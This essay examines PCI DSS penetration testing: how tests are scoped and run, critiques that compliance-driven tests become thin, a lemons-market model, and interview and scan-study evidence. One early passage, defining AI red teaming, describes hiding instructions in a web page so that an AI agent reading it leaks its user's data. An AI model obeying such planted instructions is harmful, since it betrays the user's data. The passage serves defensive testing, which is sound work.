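# Penetration testing done for compliance: the criticisms, the remedies, and what they offer AI red teaming

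## What a penetration test is and why card companies require one

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The company that owns the system hires testers, or assigns its own staff, to break in as a criminal would and show how far a real intruder could get. Some companies commission tests because they want to find this out, and others because a customer, a regulator or a contract requires it. One of the best-known requirements is in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that handle card data and requires a test at least once every 12 months.

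Security practitioners have long complained that compliance-driven tests, bought mainly because a rule requires them, tend to be narrow and to suit whoever pays. The industry has tried several remedies. These now matter to AI red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, because many of them also work for the company whose product they are testing.

### Scans, tests and red-team exercises

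People often confuse a penetration test with a vulnerability scan, which is a mostly automated search for known weaknesses. A scan might report that a web server runs outdated software. A penetration tester would use a flaw in that software to get onto the server, find a password there and try it on the database. A red-team exercise is a longer simulated attack on a whole organisation that also tests whether the defenders notice and respond.

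In the table below, the columns for scans and penetration tests follow the *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains PCI DSS. The guidance has no column for red-team exercises, so ours follows ordinary industry usage.

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify and rank weaknesses that could lead to a break-in | Find ways to exploit weaknesses and defeat security features | Simulate a real attacker's campaign and test the defenders' response |
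| Method | Automated tools, with manual checks of what they flag | Manual work, with tools as aids | Manual and usually covert, often including deception of staff |
| Duration | Seconds to minutes per machine | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Output | Ranked list of potential risks | Account of each weakness, how to exploit it and how far that leads | Account of the attack and of what the defenders saw and did |
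| PCI DSS interval | Three months, and after significant changes | 12 months, and after significant changes | No requirement |

The last two columns differ clearly in how they treat defences. The PCI Security Standards Council's earlier *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) advised companies to configure their intrusion-prevention systems and web firewalls so that they would not interfere with a penetration test. The aim was to learn whether the service behind the firewall would withstand an attack if the firewall failed. A red team would want those defences running because they are part of what it tests.

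AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or product for harmful, unsafe or insecure behaviour. A tester might try to persuade a chatbot to break its safety rules, or hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent that reads the page leaks its user's data.

### How an engagement runs

When an online retailer keeps card numbers in a database behind its website, a penetration test begins with scoping, in which the retailer and the testers agree on the systems, attack methods and access the test will cover. The scope centers on the cardholder data environment, which is the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data. The retailer defines this environment, and the Council recommends that the tester and the assessor check it for omissions. The retailer should also give the testers a network diagram, a chart of how card data flows and a list of the networks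 it has isolated.

Testers start with full information about the systems they are testing in a "white-box" test, partial information in a "grey-box" test, and none in a "black-box" test. PCI DSS tests are typically white-box or grey-box, because a black-box test may take more time and money to meet the standard's requirement.

The two sides then authorise the test by signing rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may do, when, how far they may go, and whom they must tell. It might set the testing hours and the procedure if the testers come across a real intruder (usually they stop, and the retailer starts its emergency procedures). If the retailer rents its servers, the hosting company may also have to give permission. The parties also agree on when the test is over, which could be when the testers see restricted data without meeting the expected controls, take over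 a computer that administrators use to reach card data, or fail to get in at all.

During reconnaissance, the testers look for machines that respond, the services running on them and the versions of their software. Tools do much of this faster than people can, but the Council says explicitly that running an automated tool does not by itself satisfy the requirement, because somebody has to interpret the results and decide what to try.

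Then they attack. Suppose the search box on the retailer's site passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The testers can type database commands into it, gain control of the web application's server, and use it to attack machines that no outsider could reach directly. Testers often combine several weaknesses in this way, and the first may have looked minor in a scan. If they reach card data, they should notify the retailer immediately and record exactly what they saw and how. They should keep as little of the data as possible, because copying the whole database to a tester's laptop would expose the data the test is meant to protect.

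The report describes the scope, the method, any restrictions on the work, how the attack proceeded, and the findings in order of severity. The Council also wants it to include weaknesses that the testers noticed but did not exploit, and warns that a bare list of vulnerabilities does not serve the purpose of the test. The retailer then makes repairs. A careful retailer also checks for similar flaws elsewhere, since a programmer who left one search box open to attack may have left others.

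Finally, the testers repeat the attacks to confirm that the repairs work, and the retailer removes any accounts and tools left over from the test. If the repairs take too long, the system may have changed so much that only a new test would be accurate.

### Who is who, and what failing costs

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, leaves it to the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as the card brands and acquirers, to decide who must follow it. An acquirer, or acquiring bank, handles card payments for a merchant, meaning any business that accepts the cards. Companies that process card data for merchants, or host their systems, count as service providers and have some extra duties.

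The assessor checks whether the merchant complies with the whole standard. For large merchants, the assessor is often a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), a firm qualified by the Council. Smaller merchants assess themselves. Mastercard asks for a yearly self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ) from merchants with more than 20,000 and up to one million online Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year, and from those in its lowest tier. Some questionnaires don't cover every test. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, a page on an unofficial reference site, lists the internal penetration test only under the longest form, SAQ D.

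The tester has a separate role and needs no approval from the Council. This is a little odd, because only a vendor on the Council's approved list may run the quarterly external scan, which is a much simpler job. A merchant may even use its own employee as the penetration tester, if the employee is qualified and does not report to the managers of the systems being tested.

The duty is contractual. According to *The Compliance Atlas* (2026), a personal reference site, the card brands set the rules and the acquirers enforce them through their agreements with merchants. A sample processing agreement on Law Insider, a contract database, names the security programmes of Visa, MasterCard and Discover and requires the merchant to follow them. A brand can also waive its own requirements. Under Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025), qualifying merchants do not have to comply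 with PCI DSS, or prove compliance to Mastercard, unless a law requires it.

Failing to comply becomes expensive mainly after a theft. Under the rules in force in 2012, MasterCard could charge the acquirer for noncompliance and for the investigation, and make the acquirer reimburse the banks that had issued the affected cards. MasterCard could reduce the reimbursement by up to 100%, and compliance with PCI DSS was one factor it considered. Acquirers commonly pass such charges on to the merchant. Proof of compliance can therefore save a merchant money, apart from any security the test provides.

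### What Requirement 11.4 demands

PCI DSS has 12 principal requirements, and the eleventh concerns regular testing. The penetration testing rules sit in Requirement 11.4. They carried the number 11.3 until version 4.0 appeared in March 2022, which is a trap for anyone reading older material, because 11.3 now covers vulnerability scans. Version 4.0.1, of June 2024, added and deleted no requirements, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* explains. Its clauses on penetration testing come to this:

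- **11.4.1, methodology.** The company must write down and follow a testing method that draws on approaches the industry accepts. It must cover the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment and all critical systems, from inside and outside the network, and both applications and the network beneath them. It must take account of threats and vulnerabilities from the last 12 months. The company keeps the results, and the record of repairs, for at least 12 months.
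- **11.4.2, internal tests.** At least once every 12 months, and after any significant upgrade or change, a qualified and organisationally independent tester attacks from within the cardholder data environment and from the company's other internal networks.
- **11.4.3, external tests.** The same conditions apply to attacks from outside, on the exposed perimeter and on critical systems that public networks can reach.
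- **11.4.4, repair and retest.** The company corrects exploitable weaknesses according to its own assessment of the risk they pose. Repeat testing must then verify the corrections.
- **11.4.5, segmentation.** Segmentation means separating networks so that a break-in on one cannot reach another, and it also takes systems out of PCI DSS scope. A company that relies on it must test every such barrier at least once every 12 months and after any change to the barriers.
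- **11.4.6, service providers.** They must test segmentation at least every six months, because their networks tend to be larger and to change more often.
- **11.4.7, shared hosting.** Providers whose customers share systems, such as cloud companies, must either give customers evidence of external testing or let them run their own tests promptly. This became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

A company can also take what the standard calls the customized approach, which lets it meet a clause's stated objective in a way it designs itself. The objective for internal and external tests includes testing "as frequently as needed", with no fixed interval.

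To check the yearly tests, the assessor examines the scope of work and the results, and interviews staff about the tester's qualifications and independence, but does not repeat the attack. How much the assessor learns depends a good deal on the quality of the documents.

The PCI Security Standards Council says that a penetration test has no "pass" or "fail", and that the best outcome is a list of problems the company did not know about. In its view, a test that finds nothing typically points to shortcomings in the tester. Yet the Council lets the company choose the tester, and offers certifications and past experience only as things to consider.

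### The official guidance since 2008

The PCI Security Standards Council has explained the requirement in supplements, which advise companies but add no duties. The four-page *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) advised companies to correct any weakness that let a tester in and to repeat the test until it was "clean". Testers were to ignore flaws that could only knock a system offline, since those would not expose card data. Companies were to tell everyone affected about the timing and scope, and to test during a monitored maintenance window. This advice protects the business from disruption, but it also makes the test less like a real attack, which comes unannounced.

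A replacement of about 40 pages followed in March 2015. Its press release, *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015), cited a Verizon report that found security testing was the only area of the standard where compliance had fallen over the previous year. It also noted that poor segmentation often lets intruders compromise networks considered out of scope. A group of industry specialists wrote the new text, adding the table comparing scans with tests, advice on choosing a tester, a model report and three case studies. They wrote that the difference between a scan and a penetration test "still causes confusion within the industry".

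The September 2017 edition made only modest changes. It dropped the remark about confusion and replaced the statement that black-box tests offer very little value for PCI DSS purposes with the milder warning about time and money.

No newer edition seems to exist. The Council announcements listed beside Malone (2026), in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*, date from late September to 10 November 2026, and none is about penetration testing. So companies working to version 4.0.1 rely on advice written for version 3.2, with the old clause numbers. A revision of the standard itself is at an early stage. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments* invited feedback on version 4.0.1, including ideas on AI, between 3 June and 20 July 2026.

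According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), new Council guidance recommends adversarial testing of an AI system's safeguards to see whether anyone can bypass its restrictions. The recommendation is advisory, and existing PCI requirements take precedence over it.

### Other regimes

Card companies are not alone in calling for penetration tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, provides for threat-led penetration testing, a red-team exercise on live systems that is based on intelligence about real attackers and overseen by a financial authority. pentest.qa's *Security Testing for Global Regulated Financial Services* extends that duty to AI systems used for credit decisions and customer service, though the company sells such tests and so has an interest in a broad reading. Synack's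 *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements*, also from a seller of tests, names three American frameworks for which its reports can supply evidence: SOC 2, for audits of service companies' controls; HIPAA, the health privacy law; and FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. This connection is looser than the one in PCI DSS, since an auditor may welcome a test report even where no clause requires a test.

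## The complaint as an argument: why a required test tends to become a thin one

Critics of penetration testing usually make one of two complaints. The first is that the companies buying tests often have little reason to want good ones, so they end up with thin ones. The second is that even a good test, done by a capable team with a free hand, does little to make a company secure. Critics often make both complaints in the same talk or blog post, but the two call for different remedies. A stricter rule about who may choose the tester, for example, might help against bad incentives but wouldn't help if the method itself doesn't work.

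### The complaint about method

This is the older complaint, and Geer and Harthorne (2002) argued it from logic. Testers can prove that a system is insecure by breaking in, but they cannot prove that it is secure, because nobody has a complete list of the possible ways in. Similarly, a doctor cannot prove that a patient has no hidden disease. According to *Penetration Testing Professional Ethics* (Pierce, Jones and Warren, 2006), Geer and Harthorne also expected testing to turn into quality assurance by checklist.

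Marcus Ranum, who had written firewall software in the 1990s, listed "penetrate and patch" among *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The term means attacking a system, fixing the hole, and then looking for the next one. Ranum thought this toughened a badly designed system by trial and error without ever making it a good one. If it worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of fixing two or three a month. He also knew of networks that criminals kept breaking into even though testers had attacked them many times. These examples show that testing is not enough, but not that the networks would have been just as secure without it.

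The boldest forecast came at the end of 2008 from Brian Chess, a co-founder of Fortify Software, which sold tools for checking source code. Chess said in an interview carried by IT World Canada that penetration testing was on its deathbed and would come back as part of routine monitoring, because customers wanted to prevent holes and not just find them. *Penetration Testing in 2009* (SensePost, 2008) pointed out that this view suited Chess's business, though SensePost had an interest too, since it sells security tests. SensePost also reprinted a twelve-point reply by Ivan Arce, whose company, Core, sold software for penetration testers. Arce argued that a 35-year-old practice does not usually vanish in 12 months, that companies would keep running old and buggy software however well programmers wrote new software, and that various rules required the tests anyway.

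By March 2009 Chess was writing only that testing would become one part of a wider programme. *Thoughts On Pentesting Must Evolve Or Die* (2009), a post on the security blog Carnal0wnage, quoted his article with approval. In late 2010 another security blog, Securosis, called the death of testing "greatly exaggerated". Arce had been right, but his point about rules is an odd defence of testing, because companies will keep buying a service they are required to buy whether or not it works.

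Haroon Meer, of the security firm Thinkst, made the fullest version of the complaint about method in a talk at the 44Con conference in London in 2011. In the annotated slides, *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today*, Meer argues that a company asking how to become more secure should not start with a penetration test, even if the scope and the testers are good. He sets aside the tests that most people complain about, which have useless testers or crippled scopes, where the customer lets the testers attack only two machines.

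Meer had asked friends in the industry how many good "zero-days" an outsider would need to reach a company's most valuable data. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. He expected the answer to be three, but almost everyone said one. The poll was informal, but its result is awkward for an industry whose customers had been paying for tests for years. Meer also cited an estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 per zero-day, a price that criminals could afford.

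Testers seldom use them. Meer quotes an estimate that developing one takes about 450 hours, which is far more than a normal engagement allows. And a tester who did bring one would show the customer only what an attacker could do with that particular flaw.

He also thought that testers had stopped imitating attackers and begun imitating other testers. Web browsers were by then the most vulnerable software that companies ran, yet testers hardly mentioned them in their reports and still went through the results of server scans. Testers also differ in their habits. One team might get in with a zero-day, another with a database attack and reused passwords, and a third with a deceptive email to an employee. Each team's customer can be happy with the report it gets while the other two routes stay open.

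Meer proposed giving the tester a set of cards, perhaps five, each standing for a zero-day. A tester who plays one says "give me control of that server", gets it, and carries on from there. The number of cards depends on how many zero-days the customer's likely opponents could afford. The customer then learns what happens after the first defence fails, and the testers can still find things by chance that nobody would notice on a network diagram, such as an unimportant machine that holds everyone's passwords.

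SensePost's *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012) is a reply by a practitioner with almost 13 years in security testing. He liked the cards and wanted to try them, but he did not think anyone was selling tests as the solution to insecurity, any more than doctors sell cholesterol tests as the solution to heart attacks. He wrote that most of SensePost's customers used the attack as one phase of a broader assessment to learn how secure they were.

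He also asked why Meer had singled out the zero-day, when there could equally be a card for a malicious administrator, a back door in purchased software, or a break-in at a supplier. He proposed threat modelling, in which the customer and the tester model the whole environment, list every risk they can think of, rank them, and test in that order.

The reply works well for customers who want to learn something. But a merchant that buys a test because PCI DSS requires one may have no broader assessment that the test is part of, and then Meer's objection stands. A patient also learns something from a cholesterol reading whether it is high or low, while a company learns much less from hearing that the testers did not get in, if one unknown flaw would have let them in.

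### The complaint about incentives

Ranum also touched on incentives, writing that testing a hopeless network only stops managers and auditors from bothering the administrators. In the same year, Arkin, Stender and McGraw described how this happens, in a passage that Pierce and colleagues quote. The testers find a handful of bugs and look clever, the builders fix them and look cooperative, and the executives tick security off their list and go back to business.

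As an argument, the complaint has four premises:

1. The buyer wants the certificate more than the security.
2. The buyer sets the scope, the time and the tester.
3. Findings cost the buyer money or standing.
4. Relying parties cannot tell a thorough test from a thin one.

If all of them hold, tests drift towards the minimum that will pass, even if nobody lies. Suppose several testing firms all do honest work, some more thorough than others, and a company rehires whichever firm caused it the least trouble for the money. After a few years the company will probably have a shallow tester, and the more thorough firms will have lost the customer or learned to quote for fewer days.

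Much of the evidence about what buyers want comes from people who sell tests. Netragard, in *What you don't know about compliance…*, estimates that roughly 80% of the businesses that approach it want a test only for compliance. That is one firm's impression, and the firm advertises itself as the alternative to such tests. Financial Cryptography's *load up on Steel, and shoot it out!* (2010) quotes from a debate about PCI DSS among security specialists. One speaker described companies whose bosses cut the budget for defending against targeted attacks, and gave a chief information officer's reason: "I might get hacked, but I will get fined."

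Many buyers have other motives, though. Stefan Friedli, a co-founder of a testing standard, lists five motives for buying a test in his conference slides, *The 99¢ Heart Surgeon Dilemma*: obeying a rule, obeying a boss, finding vulnerabilities, trying out the defenders and simulating a realistic attack. One company can easily have several of these at once. Its security team may hope to learn something while its finance department wants the lowest acceptable quote. So the premise is too strong if it is meant to cover every buyer. The argument requires only that whoever approves the spending is accountable for the certificate and not for the depth of the test.

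PCI DSS has its own rules on timing, scope and who may test, but within those rules the company buying the test draws the boundary of its cardholder data environment, picks the tester and decides how many days to pay for. Kennedy (2010), in *Traditional Penetration Testing is DEAD*, made fun of customers who let testers attack only their "PCI zone", since attackers accept no such limit. Val Smith (2012), a tester who answered Meer on a mailing list, complained that common scoping practice gets in the way of the most useful work, and added that real testing is expensive and takes a long time.

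Somebody still has to set limits, and the owner of a system can have honest reasons for them. In *Under Attack*, the technology writer Garfinkel (2003) describes letting a company run an automated attack tool against his home server. The tool found a script that needed ten seconds of processor time and called it 30 times a minute, and mail stopped arriving for about an hour. Garfinkel also tells of testers who were attacking one company, accidentally broke into a second through a private line between the two, and ended up in a lawsuit. Cost is another honest reason. As Friedli remarks, no tester ever turned down more time, so a customer who trims a proposal may just be resisting a sales pitch. But a prudent limit can look exactly like an evasive one on paper.

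**The burden of findings.** In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a company that pays for a thick report on everything wrong with its network and can't afford to fix it all. The report could later make someone look bad, or an opposing lawyer could get hold of it after a breach and ask why the company documented its holes and left them open. Schneier concludes that the safest thing to do with the report after reading it is probably to shred it. PCI DSS adds to the expense of findings, because the company must correct exploitable weaknesses and pay for a retest.

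There are two good objections to this. Schneier raised one himself, that a security manager may want a big, scary report to persuade the boss to spend more. The other came from a reader, Stacy Bresler, who commented under the essay that choosing not to look for weaknesses could be just as damaging in court as finding them and doing nothing. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to have some test, but a thin test serves that purpose fairly well. It lets the company say that it looked, and it leaves few recorded weaknesses that the company failed to fix.

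The ideal result for such a company is probably a short list of problems that are cheap to fix. A few modest findings look like diligence, while an empty report might make an assessor suspicious, because the PCI Security Standards Council treats a test that finds nothing as a sign of a weak tester.

Outsiders have difficulty judging the quality of a penetration test. A failed break-in could mean that there was no hole or that the testers missed it, and Garfinkel gave this as his reason for never having been a great fan of these tests. Pete Herzog, who co-founded the organisation behind an open manual for security testers, compares the service with dentistry in an interview for Infosec Institute's *Standards for Penetration Testing*. The patient cannot see what the dentist sees and has to take the diagnosis on trust. A bank or a customer that relies on someone else's test has even less to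 go on, because it did not choose the tester.

This premise holds better for some outsiders than for others. An expert who reads the full report can often recognise the crude cases. Friedli's slides mention reports that were repackaged output from a scanning program, and others where the tester had accidentally pasted in another customer's name. But a well-written report on three days of light work is harder to catch, because it doesn't show which attacks nobody tried unless the testers list them.

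Friedli says that bad work can come from inexperience or plain error as well as bad faith, and quotes the old rule that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity can explain. Bad reports alone therefore do not prove the complaint about incentives. Better evidence would be buyers who knew a better test was available, could afford it, and still chose the thin one.

### The market for lemons and its limit

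Critics of security products often borrow an argument the economist George Akerlof made about used cars. Anderson and Moore give a simple version in *Information Security Economics*. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are good cars worth $2,000 and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that. The good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. In *A Security Market for Lemons*, Schneier (2007) thought that good security products fail because buyers similarly have no reliable sign of quality. Meer said much the same of testing companies in his talk, although the point has little to do with his main complaint.

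Suppose, for illustration, that a careful penetration test costs its seller $30,000 to carry out and is worth $40,000 to a buyer who wants security. A thin test costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 to the same buyer. Both kinds of seller could make a profit if buyers could tell the tests apart.

Now suppose that buyers cannot tell careful tests from thin ones, and that half of the sellers are careful. A test is then worth $25,000 on average, midway between $40,000 and $10,000, so buyers offer at most that. Careful sellers would lose $5,000 on every job at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only thin tests remain, they offer at most $10,000.

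On these figures, careful sellers can survive only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market. Otherwise the average test is worth less than the $30,000 that a careful one costs. Even above that threshold, their position is fragile. If four sellers in five are careful, buyers will pay up to $34,000. At that price a careful seller earns $4,000 on a job and a thin one earns $26,000, which encourages more thin sellers to enter the market.

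The figures assume that careful work costs the buyer more. Netragard denies this and says that compliance tests are typically more expensive because their sellers charge by the number of network addresses. A customer with ten addresses pays for all ten, even if only one is in use. Kennedy, who worked in corporate security at the time and was not selling tests, described the reverse. He said businesses could not tell a cheap scan from a proper test and bought the cheapest. Bos (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, describing wildly different quotes for supposedly the same test, some of them from firms that do little more than run automated scans. Bos works for a firm that sells the more thorough kind.

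*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) objects that the seller in Akerlof's story knows the quality of the car, whereas a seller of security usually doesn't know whether the product will stop an attacker. In an example close to a penetration test, a homeowner could hire a burglar to try out an alarm, but couldn't know whether this burglar was honest, competent or typical of other burglars. When neither buyer nor seller knows whether a product works, Grigg argues, buyers herd towards "best practices", which protect them from blame more than from attack.

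Grigg is right about outcomes, and Anderson and Moore themselves note that some software vendors do not know how secure their own product is. But testers do know how much work they did. A firm that ran a scanner for an afternoon and called the result a penetration test knows this, and its customer may not. The lemons model therefore fits the market for testing effort, even if it does not fit the market for security.

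If the problem is that buyers don't know what a good test contains, telling them should help, and testers have tried. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) grew out of a discussion in early 2009 about the "value (or lack of)" of penetration testing, according to its *FAQ*. In November 2010 one of its founders, Chris Nickerson, found that a "penetration test" a client had bought earlier was only a scan. He told the Infosec Institute that he had seen hundreds like it and had finally had enough. He emailed other testers who had the same grievance, and about twenty of them met at the ShmooCon conference, according to *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released* (Kennedy, 2011), written when the first outline came out that March.

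The founders of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) wanted a baseline that customers could demand, with higher levels for companies that needed more, but even sympathetic testers had doubts. Rob Havelt, who had contributed to the outline, said he would campaign against PTES if it ever became a mandatory checklist. Herzog observed that once every firm offers the same steps, "the real difference is often just price".

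A clear standard would help a buyer who wants security but can't judge quality, though it wouldn't help with one who wants only the certificate. Suppose the certificate saves a merchant $50,000 in charges and lost contracts, the assessor accepts either kind of test, and each seller charges what the work costs.

| | Careful test | Thin test |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Worth to a buyer who wants security | $40,000 | $10,000 |
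| That buyer's gain | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Worth to a buyer who wants only the certificate | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| That buyer's gain | $20,000 | $42,000 |

Both buyers in the table know exactly what they are getting. The buyer who wants security picks the careful test, while the buyer who wants the certificate picks the thin one and saves $22,000. That saving is the difference in price between the two tests, so it stays the same whether the certificate is worth $50,000 or $5 million. If anything, good information helps the buyer who wants the certificate find the cheapest test that will pass.

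Most companies presumably fall between the two. On these figures, a company buys the careful test only if the extra security, minus the trouble it expects from the extra findings, is worth more than $22,000 to it.

The merchant's choice changes once a thin test no longer earns the certificate. This requires the assessor, the bank or the customer to be able to recognise a thin test and willing to refuse it. Better information can therefore help with the incentive complaint, but only if it reaches those parties. Giving the merchant more information does not help.

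### The case for a mandatory minimum

The best defence of required tests is that many companies would otherwise do nothing. Chuvakin (2009), in *Five Reasons to Dislike PCI DSS*, agreed that the standard is not enough, but called it a useful starting point for many organisations that "would otherwise not start AT ALL" and would keep their customers' card numbers in a text file on an old web server. One specialist quoted by Financial Cryptography compared these companies to children who do their homework only when told to. On this view, critics are wrong to compare the thin test with a careful one, because the real alternative was no test.

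Bob Russo, then head of the PCI Security Standards Council, made a similar point to eWeek after several large thefts of card data. He said people could call the standard a failure because of the thefts, but nobody knew how many more there would have been without it. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply lists breaches, but it doesn't show that the standard prevented any, and Russo offered no estimate.

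Chuvakin also argued that companies which fake their security have only themselves to blame. That seems right, but the complaint about incentives is a prediction about what companies will do, and it can be true even if every faker is fully at fault. People who write a rule that makes doing so cheap and profitable should expect a good deal of faking.

Netragard rejects the idea that a poor test is better than none. It writes that if the rules for bulletproof vests were as loose as the rules for penetration tests, a manufacturer could test its vests with squirt guns. The comparison is unfair to thin tests in one respect, because a squirt gun finds no bad vests, while even a quick penetration test may find a default password or a server that nobody has updated in years. For a company that had never been tested, these may be the most important problems to find.

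A thin test can still do harm. The company, or someone relying on it, may take the result as a sign of safety and relax. The required test may also use up money that would have gone to something better, as happened to the budget for targeted attacks in the 2010 debate.

Whether a mandate helps overall therefore depends on what companies would have done without it. With the invented figures, a company that moves from no test to a thin one gains $10,000 worth of security, while one that switches from careful tests to a thin one, because nobody asks for more, loses $30,000 worth. Ignoring the price of the tests, the mandate helps overall if it makes more than three companies start testing for each one that cuts back. Chuvakin and the critics could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the mandate, because they have different companies in mind.

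## What interviews, experiments and breach records show

If the complaint about incentives is right, companies will trim their tests when findings have bad consequences for them, and the people relying on the results will not notice. Researchers have examined parts of this by interviewing buyers and testers, by ordering scans of an online shop full of planted flaws, and by changing who chose and paid a group of pollution auditors in India. Investigations of stolen card data and statistics from assessment firms add a little more evidence. Most of the evidence is about practices similar to penetration testing, so what it shows about penetration tests depends heavily on how similar they are to those practices.

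### Buyers who fear findings

*The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) reports on 46 interviews with 54 people, mostly in Britain. Thirty-two of the people worked for testing firms, 15 for organisations that bought tests, and nine for bodies that oversee the trade (two people spoke in two roles). The buyers ranged from firms with fewer than ten employees to organisations with more than 1,000, and five of them came from local government. The British Standards Institution was a partner in the work and employed McGarr. Because it writes standards, it had an interest in the project's question of whether penetration testing needed more of them.

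The interviews are most relevant to the premise that findings hurt the buyer. Under a British government scheme called CHECK, approved firms test public bodies that want to join a shared government network. Several buyers told the interviewers that other public bodies were deliberately narrowing the scope of these tests because the scheme punished them for whatever the testers found. Two testing firms had heard the same.

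This is partly hearsay. Nobody said that their own organisation had done it, and people may be quick to believe such things of their peers. But few people would confess to it in an interview, so interviews may not be able to produce better evidence. Poor guidance is a more innocent explanation for some narrow scopes. The official advice on scoping a CHECK test ran to four pages, only two of which had any content, and buyers asked for more.

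One buyer insisted on a broad scope. A single wide test costs less than one test for the network and a separate, voluntary one for everything else. But Knowles and colleagues thought the scheme discouraged broad scopes, because a wider test finds more problems and makes an organisation look worse than its peers. If they are right, some public bodies pay extra to keep certain findings out of the official test.

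One tester said that clients are "looking for a tick in the box and resent any issues found". Others complained that buyers chose mainly on price and gave them little chance to discuss what was needed. Testers who lose work to cheaper rivals would probably say this even if it weren't true, but it matches what the buyers said about one another.

More surprisingly, many "penetration tests" involved no penetration. Some firms exploited the weaknesses they found only if the customer asked, and otherwise described what an attacker could probably do. One firm said most of its clients disliked exploitation. Hospitals and shops have good reason to worry about a live system going down, though some buyers may prefer not to see the damage. Some testers also said that engagements had become too short to test an exploit safely before using it. One firm described customers who gave the testers access to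 a machine and told them to carry on as if the attack had worked. This can teach the customer a good deal, and it resembles Haroon Meer's idea of giving testers cards that stand for successful attacks.

Assessors collect the evidence that companies offer as proof of compliance, which gives them another view of the buyer's side. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) describes most organisations as doing only what PCI DSS explicitly requires and producing the minimum evidence for it, often to save money. The report gives no count of these organisations. Verizon also has a commercial reason to describe the usual effort as inadequate, because it sells PCI DSS assessments and much of the report recommends ways to run a more ambitious compliance programme. Still, the description agrees with the interviews, and Verizon would not obviously gain by insulting its customers.

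### Whether anyone can see the difference

Buyers would have less reason to buy a superficial test if relying parties could easily recognise one. The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed had trouble recognising one even when they had paid for it themselves. One client said it almost felt as though "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Buyers often could not tell testing firms apart, including some that held official approval.

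Eight clients from eight organisations gave verdicts on the reports that ranged from "very impressed" to "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a vulnerability scanner). Testers were generally satisfied with their own reports but scornful of other testers' reports. Small clients thought most highly of the reports they received, while larger ones, which usually had more technical staff, saw more variation. Perhaps the small clients had simpler systems and were easier to serve well, but it is at least as likely that they could not see what was missing.

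Some of the gaps benefited the sellers. Only nine of the 32 testers said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a command that the customer could run to reproduce the flaw and check the repair. Most firms offered a retest instead, usually at an extra charge. One tester called leaving such material out a "business decision". Some buyers wanted more than they got, although critics usually blame superficial testing on buyers who want little.

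These interviews have limits. The interviewers did not ask everyone every question, and the sample was not random. They focused on what happens before and after the technical work because they knew testers were hostile to standardising the work itself. The results are about ten years old.

Nobody in the interviews knew how many flaws a given test had missed. To find out, a researcher has to plant known flaws and count how many the test detects. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) did this for vulnerability scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. They built an online shop with OpenCart, which real merchants use, and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, and the card industry's rules required a merchant to repair 26 of those 29.

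They then ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary merchant would. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company insisted on, then ordered another scan to see whether the shop would pass. The flaws that remained when it passed showed how much a merchant could leave unfixed and still be certified.

Four of the six services were on the PCI Security Standards Council's approved list. To join, a service pays a fee and is evaluated on a test site supervised by the Council. Rahaman and colleagues kept the companies anonymous, partly because some forbid customers to publish such comparisons.

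| Approved service | Price per year | Planted flaws reported, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | 16 | 15 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have the same results because the cheaper company used the more expensive one's equipment, so a merchant could pay $495 or $2,995 for the same scan. The cheapest approved service left fewer flaws in place than the most expensive. Four services are too few to establish a pattern, but price was not a reliable sign of quality among these. The two unapproved services passed the shop with 20 or more flaws still in it.

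All six companies missed both flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login page. These flaws were similar to the one in the search box that let testers into the retailer's server. None of the companies reported that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. They had evidently tried, since their scanners each sent about 24,000 to 147,000 requests, far more than a token check would need. Flaws in web applications are hard for an automated tool to detect from outside.

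Lack of skill explains only part of this. Every service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean an automatic fail under the Council's guidance, but only two treated it as one. Scanners 1 and 4 reported 17 flaws and required repairs to ten. Five of the six services broke the guidance by passing the shop despite problems they had reported. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict company may lose frustrated customers to a lenient one. They did not investigate the companies' motives, and some of the leniency may come from careless settings, but it is what we would expect if the complaint about incentives is right.

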